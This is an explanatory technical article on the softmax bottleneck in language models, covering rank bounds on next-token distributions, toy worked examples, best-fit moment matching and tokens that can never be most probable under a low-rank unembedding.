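# The softmax bottleneck: which next-token distributions a low-rank unembedding can express

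## How a language model turns a hidden vector into token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. In nearly all current models, the network condenses the text into a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden vector, multiplies it by a large matrix to get a score for each of tens or hundreds of thousands of candidate tokens, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The hidden vector has far fewer numbers than there are candidates, which restricts the probabilities the model can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

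### Tokens, hidden states and logits

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The tokens a model can output make up its vocabulary, which has size V. A typical tokenizer, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), has 201,088 tokens. It uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often. Some of its tokens are special markers that divide a conversation into messages and do not occur in ordinary prose.

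The context is the sequence of tokens before the one to be predicted. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given its context. So a model only needs to supply a distribution over the next token for any context, meaning V non-negative numbers that add up to 1. To write text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

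The network computes a hidden state h from the context. This is a vector of d numbers, where d is called the hidden size. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, builds this vector up over dozens of layers. Here h always means the final version, which enters the output layer.

The output layer consists of the unembedding matrix W, also known as the LM head, which has V rows and d columns. Each token t has its own row, w_t, and its score, the logit, is

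logit_t = w_t·h + b_t

The dot product w_t·h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It equals the length of w_t times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them, so a token scores high when its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state. The bias b_t raises or lowers the token's score by the same amount in every context. Many models have no explicit bias, and Yang and colleagues leave it out of their formula.

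Training sets the values in W, which then stay the same for every context. Only h changes with the context, so the earlier layers can affect the prediction only through the d numbers in h. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that researchers have put great effort into redesigning the hidden layers of language models, while the output has stayed a single linear map followed by a softmax.

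A model also needs an input matrix, with one row of d numbers per token, to turn tokens into vectors. Under weight tying, the model also uses this matrix as W.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Counting columns instead of rows gives the same number, so the rank cannot exceed the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. Since W has d columns, its rank is at most d, however many tokens the vocabulary contains.

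### The softmax

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_t = exp(logit_t) / (exp(logit_1) + exp(logit_2) + … + exp(logit_V))

The exponential is always positive, so no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero, and a higher logit always means a higher probability. The denominator is the same for every token and drops out of any comparison between two of them:

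p_s / p_t = exp(logit_s − logit_t)

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 10 higher is about 22,000 times as probable.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Conversely, if two lists of logits give the same probabilities, the ratios between those probabilities are also the same. These ratios determine the differences between logits, so the two lists can differ only by a constant. Yang and colleagues prove this for many contexts at once, showing that the logits that reproduce a given set of distributions are exactly the log-probabilities plus one arbitrary number for each context.

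A list of V logits therefore has only V − 1 degrees of freedom that affect the probabilities. An increase of 2 in one token's logit means little unless we know how the other logits changed. A common remedy is to subtract the mean of all V logits before making comparisons.

Doubling every logit squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so a token that was 10 times as probable as another becomes 100 times as probable. If the unembedding has no bias, doubling the hidden vector h doubles every logit.

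The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability:

log p_t = logit_t − log(exp(logit_1) + … + exp(logit_V))

The term on the right is again the same for all tokens, so log-probabilities are logits with a particular constant subtracted, and applying the softmax to them returns the same distribution. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over the tokens that came next in the training text. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens.

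### The final normalisation

The formula for the logits would allow them to grow without limit if h could be arbitrarily long. In a real transformer it cannot, because a normalisation layer sits just before W. OpenAI applies root mean square normalisation before every block of the gpt-oss models, and transformers built on this plan normally apply it once more after the last block. Write x for the vector that leaves the last block. The layer first measures the typical size of its coordinates,

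rms(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

and then computes each coordinate of the hidden state as

h_i = g_i · x_i / rms(x)

where the gains g_i are learned numbers, the same in every context.

For example, if d = 2 and x = (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, about 3.54, and dividing x by it gives about (0.85, 1.13), a vector of length √2. Starting from (30, 40) gives the same result. In general, the division leaves a vector of length √d, which is about 85 for a hidden size of 7,168. Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the length very slightly smaller. The gains then stretch or shrink individual coordinates, so the possible hidden states lie on a stretched sphere. None of them can be longer than √d times the largest gain.

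The logits of two tokens differ by at most the length of w_s − w_t times the length of h, plus any difference in bias. This limits every gap in a finished model, so no context can push a probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Further training could raise the limit through larger gains or longer rows in W.

The layer does not, however, take away any direction. As long as no gain is zero, h can point anywhere: to aim it along some vector u, the last block only has to output x_i = u_i / g_i. A proof that lets h be any point in d-dimensional space is thus right about the directions available to a model with this layer, though too generous about the lengths. (Whether the earlier layers ever produce a given x for some actual text is a separate matter.)

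GPT-2 and other older models use a different version, layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing by their standard deviation, applies the gains, and finally adds a learned offset β. The subtraction costs one dimension of freedom, because the coordinates must add up to zero before the gains act on them. The offset has a more interesting effect. If n stands for the vector after the gains, then h = n + β, and

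w_t·h = w_t·n + w_t·β

The second term does not depend on the context. It acts as b_t in the logit formula, so a model can have an output bias even if its code contains no bias in the output layer. This bias is less flexible than a free one because d numbers determine all V biases. Some programmers leave it out. Mintlify's *gpt config*, a documentation page for a GPT-2-style code base, describes a switch that removes the offsets from the normalisation layers along with the biases of the linear layers. Root mean square normalisation usually has no offset.

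### How large d and V are in practice

GPT-2 small, the smallest model in a family from 2019, has a hidden size of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on labelling the internal features of language models, gives these figures, as does the default configuration on Hugging Face, the model repository. The table compares them with the figures for five newer models with public weights; the two gpt-oss models share a row.

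| Model | Hidden size d | Vocabulary V | V/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 65.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,560 | 248,320 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 129,280 | 18.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 163,840 | 22.9 |

Alibaba's Qwen group marks its vocabulary size of 248,320 as "padded", which means that W has some spare rows beyond the real tokens, usually to make its dimensions convenient for the hardware. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rounds the vocabulary to 128K, and the exact number comes from a copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a vocabulary of 160K, while SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives 163,840 from the configuration file.

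In 2017, Yang and colleagues put the usual d in the hundreds and the vocabulary at around 100,000. V/d is now much lower in the largest open models, but even DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 18 tokens for every coordinate of its hidden state. Small models have higher ratios because developers tend to use one tokenizer for a whole family. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has the same 248,320 rows and a hidden size of 4,096, so its V/d is about 61 instead of 97.

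A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its hidden size d. The two gpt-oss models have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters, but they have the same hidden size and vocabulary, so W has the same shape in both. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has the same hidden size as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. A developer can make a model much bigger without changing d by adding layers or expert blocks (parallel sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token).

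The models also differ in whether they tie their weights. GPT-2 does by default, and so does Qwen3.5-4B, which avoids storing a second matrix of 248,320 by 2,560, or about 0.64 billion parameters in a model with 4 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps separate input and output matrices. gpt-oss must do the same, because OpenAI reports 1.16 billion parameters for the input and output matrices combined, and a single matrix of 201,088 by 2,880 has 0.58 billion.

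### A toy model with four tokens

Real output layers are too large to picture, but one with d = 2 and four tokens fits on a sheet of paper. Let the tokens be A, B, C and D, with these rows in W:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1), D = (0, 0)

There is no bias and no normalisation layer, so the hidden state h = (h_1, h_2) can be any point in the plane. The four logits are h_1, h_2, −h_1 − h_2 and 0. W has rank 2 because rows A and B are linearly independent, row C is −A − B, and row D is zero. The four rows add up to zero, so the logits have a mean of zero in every context and don't need to be centred.

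For the hidden state h = (2, 1), the exponentials of the four logits sum to 11.157, and dividing each exponential by this sum gives the token probabilities.

| Token | Row in W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.662 | −0.412 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.244 | −1.412 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.050 | 0.004 | −5.412 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.412 |

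Each token's log-probability is its logit minus 2.412, the logarithm of 11.157. Adding 3 to all four logits makes them 5, 4, 0 and 3. The exponentials then sum to 224.1, and A's is 148.4, so its probability is still 0.662.

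## The rank argument: why one matrix cannot fit every distribution

The toy model's hidden state has two coordinates, while a distribution over four tokens has three degrees of freedom. As long as W stays the same, some distributions must be missing. Yang and colleagues extended this observation to a whole language. Their argument has three premises:

- Every context has a true next-token distribution, in which every token has a probability above zero.
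- The model multiplies its hidden state by the same W in every context and then applies the softmax.
- The true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token, form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1.

It follows that the model's distribution is wrong in at least one context, however good the layers before W may be.

### The proof

The hidden states for N contexts form the rows of an N × d matrix H. The logits for all the contexts are the product HW^T, where W^T is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each row of this product is a weighted sum of the same d lists of V numbers, the columns of W, and the weights are the coordinates of that context's hidden state. The product therefore has rank at most d.

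The log-probabilities in a context are its logits minus a constant, which means subtracting a multiple of a list of V ones. Every row of the model's log-probability matrix is therefore a weighted sum of the same d + 1 lists, the d columns of W and the list of ones, so the matrix has rank at most d + 1.

If the true matrix has a higher rank than the model's matrix, the two cannot be equal. They must differ in at least one row, and the model gives the wrong distribution for that row's context.

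The proof does not depend on how the network computes the hidden states, so more layers or more training data would change H but not the bound. The proof also holds for a language with infinitely many contexts, because any finite set of contexts whose matrix has high enough rank is enough for the contradiction.

Yang and colleagues checked the bound on Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The log-probabilities of a softmax model with d = 400 had a measured rank of 400. A mixture of softmaxes averages several softmax distributions, so the proof does not cover it, and its log-probabilities had a measured rank of 9,981.

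The limit of d + 1 is slightly too loose. Logits only have to match the true log-probabilities up to one constant per context, so an exact fit requires some choice of constants that reduces the rank of the true matrix to d or less. Yang and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient, provided that the network can produce the hidden states the fit requires. Subtracting the mean from each row gives the lowest possible rank, because it is a linear operation, which cannot raise the rank, and it gives the same result whatever constants we start from. An exact fit is therefore possible if and only if the centred matrix of true log-probabilities has rank at most d.

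A small example shows the difference between the two conditions. Let d = 1, with three tokens and no bias, and let the true distributions in two contexts be (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Their log-probabilities form a matrix of rank 2, which is d + 1. After centring, the rows are proportional to (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1). A model with one hidden coordinate can only produce centred logits that are multiples of a single vector, so no W fits both contexts. Godey and Artzi state in a corollary that the ideal loss is attainable if and only if the true log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. That condition is necessary, but this example shows that it is not sufficient.

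An output bias adds one more fixed list to every row, which raises the bound to d + 2. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026), a paper on an alternative kind of language model, derives this bound. If we measure each logit relative to that of one reference token, we don't need to count the list of ones, and the resulting matrix has rank at most d when there is no bias.

The rank argument applies to log-probabilities, and the probabilities themselves can have full rank even when d = 1. Suppose three tokens have the unembedding rows 0, 1 and 2, and h takes the values 0, log 2 and log 3. The exponentials of the logits are then (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 9), and dividing each list by its sum gives the probabilities. These three distributions are linearly independent, so their matrix has full rank, 3. Their log-probabilities have rank only 2, so someone who measured the rank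 of a model's probabilities could easily miss the bottleneck.

### Any single distribution is within reach

If we can still choose W, the rank argument does not rule out any particular distribution. One hidden coordinate is enough to produce any distribution with no zeros. We set the first coordinate of each token's row of W to the logarithm of that token's probability and let the hidden state be (1, 0, …, 0). The logits are then the log-probabilities, and the softmax returns the original distribution.

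With d coordinates, W can store d arbitrary distributions, one in each column, and the hidden state can select the column for the current context. With a suitable W, GPT-2 small's output layer could reproduce any 768 distributions exactly, but in general it could not also reproduce a 769th. This is a limit because all contexts share the same W, and a language has vastly more than 768 contexts.

### The same limit as geometry

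Now fix W. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, restated the theorem in terms of the outputs this one matrix allows. If W has full rank, every list of log-probabilities lies in a space of d + 1 dimensions, which the columns of W and the list of ones span. (The dimension drops to d if the list of ones is itself a weighted sum of the columns, because the model then has a direction in h that raises all logits equally and achieves nothing.)

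A (d + 1)-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space is the solution set of V − 1 − d independent linear equations, so a model's log-probabilities generally satisfy that many equations in every context. GPT-2 small has 50,257 − 1 − 768 = 49,488 of these equations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 122,111 if W has full rank. GPT-2's layer normalisation removes a dimension from the hidden state, which adds one more equation with a constant on the right-hand side.

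The equations come from linear dependences among the rows of W. Suppose some coefficients sum to zero, and the rows weighted by these coefficients also sum to zero. Then the log-probabilities weighted by the same coefficients sum to zero for every h, because the weighted logits sum to zero and the logarithm of the softmax denominator cancels.

The toy model has 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 equation. Its rows satisfy A + B + C − 3D = 0, and the coefficients 1, 1, 1 and −3 add up to zero. Hence

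log p_D = (log p_A + log p_B + log p_C) / 3

in every context. D's probability is the geometric mean of the other three. The hidden state (2, 1) gave log-probabilities of −0.412, −1.412 and −5.412 for A, B and C, whose average is −2.412, exactly D's log-probability.

If a context's true distribution is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), no hidden state can produce it, because D's probability must equal the geometric mean of the first three, which is 0.1.

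A different W can produce (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) exactly. If its rows are A = (0, 1), B = (0, 0), C = (0, −1) and D = (1, 0), the hidden state (log 7, 0) gives the logits 0, 0, 0 and 1.946, and the softmax turns these into the required probabilities. But B's logit is now always halfway between A's and C's, so B's probability must be the geometric mean of theirs. This W can therefore no longer produce the old distribution, (0.662, 0.244, 0.004, 0.090), because B's probability would have to be about 0.054 instead of 0.244.

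We can also define arithmetic on distributions in a way that makes the set of a model's outputs flat. We "add" two distributions by multiplying their probabilities token by token and rescaling the products to sum to 1, which corresponds to adding the logits. With a matching rule for multiplying by a number, the distributions over V tokens form a vector space of V − 1 dimensions. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use this to describe a model's outputs as a subspace of at most d dimensions. Once we have d independent outputs, we can build all the others from them.

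For this reason, researchers can observe the bottleneck in commercial models whose weights are secret. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. Each distribution covered a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, but together they spanned only 4,600 to 4,650 dimensions. On several small open models, the same measurement matched the known hidden size exactly. The researchers guess that gpt-3.5-turbo's true hidden size is 4,096, a power of two, and that some corrupted outputs inflated their estimate. The preference for a power of two is weak evidence, since OpenAI later chose 2,880 for gpt-oss. In *Stealing part of a production language model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) confirmed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's Ada and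 Babbage, and also determined the size of gpt-3.5-turbo.

### The best fit to an unreachable target

When a target is out of reach, training pushes the model towards whatever reachable distribution has the lowest cross-entropy. We can work out which one this is. Write q for the true distribution in a context and p for the model's. With no output bias, the loss as a function of the hidden state is

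loss(h) = log(exp(w_1·h) + … + exp(w_V·h)) − (q_1 w_1 + … + q_V w_V)·h

The derivative of the first term with respect to h is p_1 w_1 + … + p_V w_V, the average of the unembedding rows weighted by the model's probabilities. The derivative of the second is the same average weighted by the true probabilities. At the minimum the two must be equal:

W^T p = W^T q

Statisticians call this condition moment matching. The loss is convex in h, so any hidden state that satisfies the condition minimizes the loss. Such a hidden state exists if q has no zeros. The best fit reproduces d weighted averages of the true distribution q, and it depends on q only through those averages.

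For the target (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) and the original toy matrix, the average row is

0.1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.1·(−1, −1) + 0.7·(0, 0) = (0, 0)

The model's average row is (p_A − p_C, p_B − p_C), so the fit must give A, B and C equal probabilities. D's probability is their geometric mean, so it equals them too. The best fit is therefore the uniform distribution, with h = (0, 0).

The fitted model's cross-entropy is log 4, or about 1.386 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A model that could output the target exactly would have a loss of 0.940 nats, the target's entropy. The bottleneck therefore adds about 0.446 nats to the loss in this context and raises the perplexity from 2.56 to 4. The fitted model gives D a probability of 0.25, while the true probability is 0.7.

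The target (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) also has an average row of (0, 0), so its best fit is uniform as well. With this W, the best fit is the same whether the context makes D very likely or rather unlikely, as long as A, B and C share the remaining probability equally.

Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, prove a general form of this result. The lowest cross-entropy that a fixed W allows equals the highest entropy among all distributions with the same average row of W as the target. In the toy example, those are the distributions that give A, B and C equal probabilities, and the uniform one has the highest entropy. The loss due to the bottleneck is the entropy of the best fit minus the entropy of the target, so the best fit to an unreachable distribution is always more spread out than the distribution itself.

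By the theorem, a larger d helps because each additional independent column of W adds another average that the fit must reproduce, which leaves fewer competing distributions. If we give the toy model a third column of (0, 0, 0, 1), only the target remains.

Finlayson and colleagues use this reasoning in reverse to improve text generation. They assume that the model has found the best fit, and ask which true distributions could have led to its output probabilities. In the toy model with h = (2, 1), the true distribution must have the same average row as the output, about (0.658, 0.239). Any such distribution gives A at least 0.658 and B at least 0.239, so both tokens must be possible. C and D could each have a true probability of zero. A sampler can therefore keep A and B and discard C and D. In other cases, the method can discard a token that has a higher model probability than one it keeps.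 In pilot experiments, it did better than ordinary probability thresholds when sampling stayed close to the most likely token. However, it assumes that the model has the best fit in every context, which a trained network only approximates.

### How well the premises hold

The second premise is true by design for any model with a standard output layer. The other two are assumptions about language, and they are harder to assess than they might seem from the proof.

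Finlayson and colleagues concede that it's unclear what the true distribution is for natural language, and suggest using the distribution from which people implicitly draw the text on the internet. We can't get this distribution by counting next tokens, because most long contexts occur only once. Godey and Artzi point out that tables of such counts therefore contain many zeros, and zero has no logarithm. Yang and colleagues assume that no true probability is zero, to allow for errors and flexibility in how people write. Finlayson and colleagues consider the alternative that "ate" is impossible after "I went to the". Its log-probability would then be minus infinity, so the matrix of log-probabilities whose rank we want would not exist.

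No softmax outputs exact zeros, so the narrow output layer doesn't cause that mismatch. But it does limit how closely the model can approximate some targets that contain zeros. In the toy model, the hidden state (10, 0) gives A a probability of 0.9999, and longer hidden states in the same direction bring the output as close to (1, 0, 0, 0) as we like. For the target (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), however, the best fit is the uniform distribution, which leaves a KL divergence of 0.288 nats.

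Yang and colleagues hypothesize that natural language is high-rank, which they say is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to prove. One of their three reasons for believing it is that language depends heavily on context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in an article on international politics, but hardly ever in a textbook on American domestic history. I don't think this supports the hypothesis much, because outputs can vary widely without having high rank. The toy model produces infinitely many different outputs with only two hidden coordinates, and a single coordinate for international politics could raise the logit of "korea" wherever that word is appropriate.

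"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also argues that if the matrix of true log-probabilities had low rank, every meaning could be built by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic components, and that linguistics and cognitive science know of no such set. But the components would only have to generate log-probabilities, not correspond to concepts that anyone has named, and current models have room for several thousand of them. The paper's remaining evidence is that its mixture of softmaxes predicted text better than ordinary softmax models did. This evidence is real but indirect, since a change to the output layer can help for reasons other than rank.

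Taken literally, the hypothesis is probably true anyway, but for an uninteresting reason. Adding even a little independent random noise to every entry of a low-rank matrix almost certainly gives it full rank. For the log-probabilities of a natural language to have exactly low rank, they would have to satisfy thousands of equations perfectly, and it's hard to see why they would. A rank above d + 1 shows only that there is some error, not how large it is. The targets (0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.28) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) both violate the toy model's equation, but the best fit has an error of 0.0023 nats for the first and 0.446 nats for the second.

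To say something about size, we need the singular values of the true matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on measure how large these pieces are, in decreasing order. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a matrix of rank d + 1 must differ from the true one by a total squared error of at least

σ_{d+2}² + σ_{d+3}² + … + σ_V²

if there are at least V contexts. Finlayson and colleagues apply this bound to language models. (Ganea and colleagues print it with a square root over the sum, which is a slip, as the error on the other side of their inequality is already squared.) If the singular values after the first d + 1 are tiny, a model can come very close to the true log-probabilities even though the true matrix has full rank.

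Squared error in log-probabilities is a poor measure of prediction quality, however. Ganea and colleagues observe that it puts most of the weight on rare tokens, because the logarithm is steepest near zero. Suppose a model gives a token one tenth of its true probability and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The squared log error for that token is the same whether its true probability is one half or one in a million. Cross-entropy rises by about 0.83 nats in the first case and 0.0000014 in the second. A large squared error may therefore come almost entirely from tokens that hardly ever occur.

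How much the bottleneck limits models on real text therefore has to be measured. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), for example, describes a test that fits an unconstrained logit matrix of rank 2,560 directly to empirical next-token distributions.

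## Tokens that can never be the most probable

In the toy model, D's probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of A, B and C. A mean can't exceed the largest of its inputs, so D can never be the single most probable token. At h = (0, 0) the four tokens tie at 1/4, and for every other hidden state at least one of A, B and C is more probable than D. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez call such a token unargmaxable, after the argmax, the item with the highest score.

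An unargmaxable token still has a positive probability in every context, because a softmax never outputs zero. That probability can never exceed 1/2, because some other token is always at least as probable. Being unargmaxable is a stronger condition than having a probability ceiling below 1, since a token with a ceiling of 0.9 can still be the most probable in many contexts.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will never pick D unless D ties for most probable. If a program instead draws tokens at random from the model's distribution, it will pick D a quarter of the time at h = (0, 0).

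### The convex-hull theorem

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The rows of A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and D's row, (0, 0), lies inside it because it is the average of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1).

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that this position is what holds a token back. In an output layer without a bias, a token whose row lies in the convex hull of the other rows is matched or beaten by another token for every hidden state. The proof takes two lines. Suppose w_t is a weighted average of other rows,

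w_t = λ_1 w_1 + λ_2 w_2 + …

Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

logit_t = λ_1 logit_1 + λ_2 logit_2 + …

An average is never above its largest term, so at least one of the other logits is at least as high as logit_t. Since this holds for every h, improving the earlier layers can't make token t more probable than every other token.

Token t can tie for the highest logit only if every token with positive weight has the same logit as t. If w_t is in the interior of the hull, a tie happens only at h = 0. For any other h, a small enough step from w_t in the direction of h stays inside the hull and reaches a point with a higher dot product with h. Some row has a dot product with h at least as high as that point's, so its token has a higher logit than t.

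Conversely, if a row lies outside the convex hull of the others, some flat boundary separates it from them, and a hidden state perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the row's side, makes its token the most probable.

Demeter and colleagues stress that the effect comes from the arrangement of the rows rather than the number of dimensions. A small d makes unargmaxable tokens possible but doesn't guarantee them. With d = 2, we could place 50,257 rows around a circle, and each would be a corner of the hull, so every token could rank first, though many rankings of the whole vocabulary would still be impossible. With the alternative toy matrix in the previous section, D can be the most probable token but B can't, because B's row is halfway between those of A and C.

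### How probable a trapped token can get

The weights λ also tell us how high the token's probability can go. Write gap_i for logit_i − logit_t. If we divide the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(logit_t), we get

p_t = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(gap_i) over all other tokens)

To find the ceiling on p_t, we need the smallest possible value of that sum. Because logit_t is the weighted average of the other logits, the weighted average of the gaps is zero. For each token with a positive weight, we can write

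exp(gap_i) = λ_i · exp(gap_i − log λ_i)

The sum of these terms is a weighted average of exponentials. The exponential function curves upwards, so this average is at least the exponential of the average exponent (a case of Jensen's inequality). The gaps average to zero, which leaves

sum of exp(gap_i) ≥ e^H, where H = −(λ_1 log λ_1 + λ_2 log λ_2 + …)

H is the entropy of the weights in nats. Tokens with zero weight only make the sum larger. Therefore

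p_t ≤ 1 / (1 + e^H)

For D, the weights are 1/3 each and H = log 3, so its probability is at most 1/4, which it reaches at h = (0, 0). If a token's row is the plain average of n other rows, its probability is at most 1/(n + 1). If the row is the plain average of all the others, this limit is 1/V, the token's probability under a uniform distribution. If the row almost coincides with one other row, H is close to zero and the limit is just under 1/2.

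There are usually many ways to write w_t as an average of other rows. Each gives a valid ceiling on the probability of t, and the weights with the highest entropy give the lowest ceiling. If the hidden state can be any vector, that lowest ceiling is exact, because some h brings the probability of t as close to it as we like. This result is the maximum-entropy theorem of Ganea and colleagues, applied to a context in which t is certain to come next. The model's loss there is at least log(1 + e^H), or 1.386 nats for D.

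Demeter and colleagues use a different bound for rows that lie on the surface of the hull but are not corners. For a given hidden state, p_t is at most 1 divided by the number of tokens whose logit equals logit_t, counting t itself. If w_t is halfway between two other rows, the bound is 1/3 when all three logits are equal, which matches the entropy formula. But this limit of 1/3 applies only to hidden states that produce the tie. If w_t is nine tenths of one row plus one tenth of another, the bound at the tie is still 1/3, but p_t can reach 0.419 at other hidden states.

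### Biases and the length of the hidden state

An output bias shifts the ceiling. The weighted average of the gaps is no longer zero but −Δ, where

Δ = b_t − (λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + …)

is the token's bias minus the weighted average of the others' biases. The same derivation then gives

p_t ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(H − Δ))

Demeter and colleagues argue that a bias changes the effect only by a constant factor, and that words inside the hull remain bounded. Both claims are correct, since the bias multiplies the highest odds the token can reach by e^Δ, which is still a finite limit. But the bias may also allow the token to rank first. If we give D a bias of 2 and leave the others at zero, its maximum probability rises from 0.25 to 0.711. D then ranks first exactly when the other three logits are all below 2, which is the case inside a triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, −4) and (−4, 2).

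The length of the hidden state therefore matters once there is a bias. Without biases, lengthening h doesn't change the order of the logits, so the hidden states that give a token the highest logit form a cone from the origin. With biases, some tokens, such as D, have the highest logit only near the origin, and others only far from it. If A has a bias of −5 and D has none, A's logit exceeds D's only when h_1 is greater than 5.

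The final normalisation layer fixes the length of the hidden state up to the gains. In the toy model with root mean square normalisation and gains of 1, that length is √2. Token A would then never be the most probable if its bias were −5, even though its row is a corner of the hull.

Without a bias, a corner token can still be the most probable after normalisation, but normalisation limits the gaps between logits and so keeps the token's probability below 1. With a hidden state of length √2, the probability of token A can't exceed about 0.66.

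### The first searches

Demeter and colleagues looked for trapped words in two small recurrent language models, an AWD-LSTM with an ordinary softmax and Yang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes. They trained both on WikiText-2, a small corpus of Wikipedia articles, with d = 50, 100 and 200. The standard program for computing convex hulls was too slow above ten dimensions, so they wrote an approximate detector. In a ten-dimensional check against the exact hull, the detector found 68% of the words inside the hull, and almost every word it flagged was inside.

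For each word, they recorded the highest probability the model gave it on the training text, then averaged these probabilities over the top 500 words in each group. In the AWD-LSTM with d = 50, this average was 0.004% for flagged words and 44.3% for the rest. A trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences and uses no dot products, reached 20.7%. With d = 200, the AWD-LSTM's averages were 0.113% and 99.0%.

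The affected words are rare, so the limitation raised overall perplexity only slightly. Blending trigram predictions into the mixture model with d = 100, in contexts likely to precede a flagged word, reduced test perplexity from 645.6 to 306.7 on flagged words, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 on all words.

The detector flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words per model, but these counts are weak evidence of how many words can never be the most probable. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest detector setting that flagged at least 1,000 words, so it would have labeled words "interior" in almost any model.

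The ceiling formula also suggests that many of the words flagged in the mixture model with d = 200 were not inside the hull. The top 500 flagged words reached an average probability of 40.0%. The ceiling applies to a mixture too, since it holds for each softmax in it. A word can reach 40% only if its row is nearly a copy of another one, for example 86% of one row plus 14% of another, and it's hard to believe that this was true of several hundred words. The biases can't explain the high probabilities either if they resembled those with d = 100, which averaged −0.13 for flagged words and 0.02 for the others.

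Demeter and colleagues speculate that mixtures of softmaxes predict text better partly because they help trapped words. For a given W without biases, a mixture can't make a trapped word more probable than every other token. In each softmax, the probability p_t of a trapped token t is a weighted geometric mean of other tokens' probabilities, so it never exceeds their arithmetic mean with the same weights. Averaging several softmaxes preserves that inequality, so some other token is still at least as probable as t. A mixture could help trapped words only by leading training to a better arrangement of W's rows.

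### An exact test

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximate detector with a test that gives a definite answer. Token t comes first at h if

(w_i − w_t)·h + (b_i − b_t) < 0

for every other token i. Each of these V − 1 inequalities confines h to one side of a flat boundary. The question is whether any point lies on the right side of all the boundaries at once, and a linear programme can answer it. (A linear programme maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities.)

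There is a catch without biases, because h = 0 makes all the logits equal, and a solver that tolerates ties would accept it for every token. So Grivas and colleagues look for the largest ball that fits inside the region where t wins. They maximise the radius r subject to

(w_i − w_t)·h + r · |w_i − w_t| ≤ b_t − b_i

for every i, where |w_i − w_t| is the distance between the two rows. A positive r means that the token can come first, and the solver also returns a hidden state where it does, which anyone can check with a single multiplication by W. If no positive r is possible, the token is unargmaxable. For D without a bias, the best r is 0. With a bias of 2, it is 1.76, the radius of the largest circle inside D's triangle.

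The programme also limits each coordinate of h to between −100 and 100, because without some limit a cone would have room for balls of any size. The researchers add that real activations don't grow arbitrarily large.

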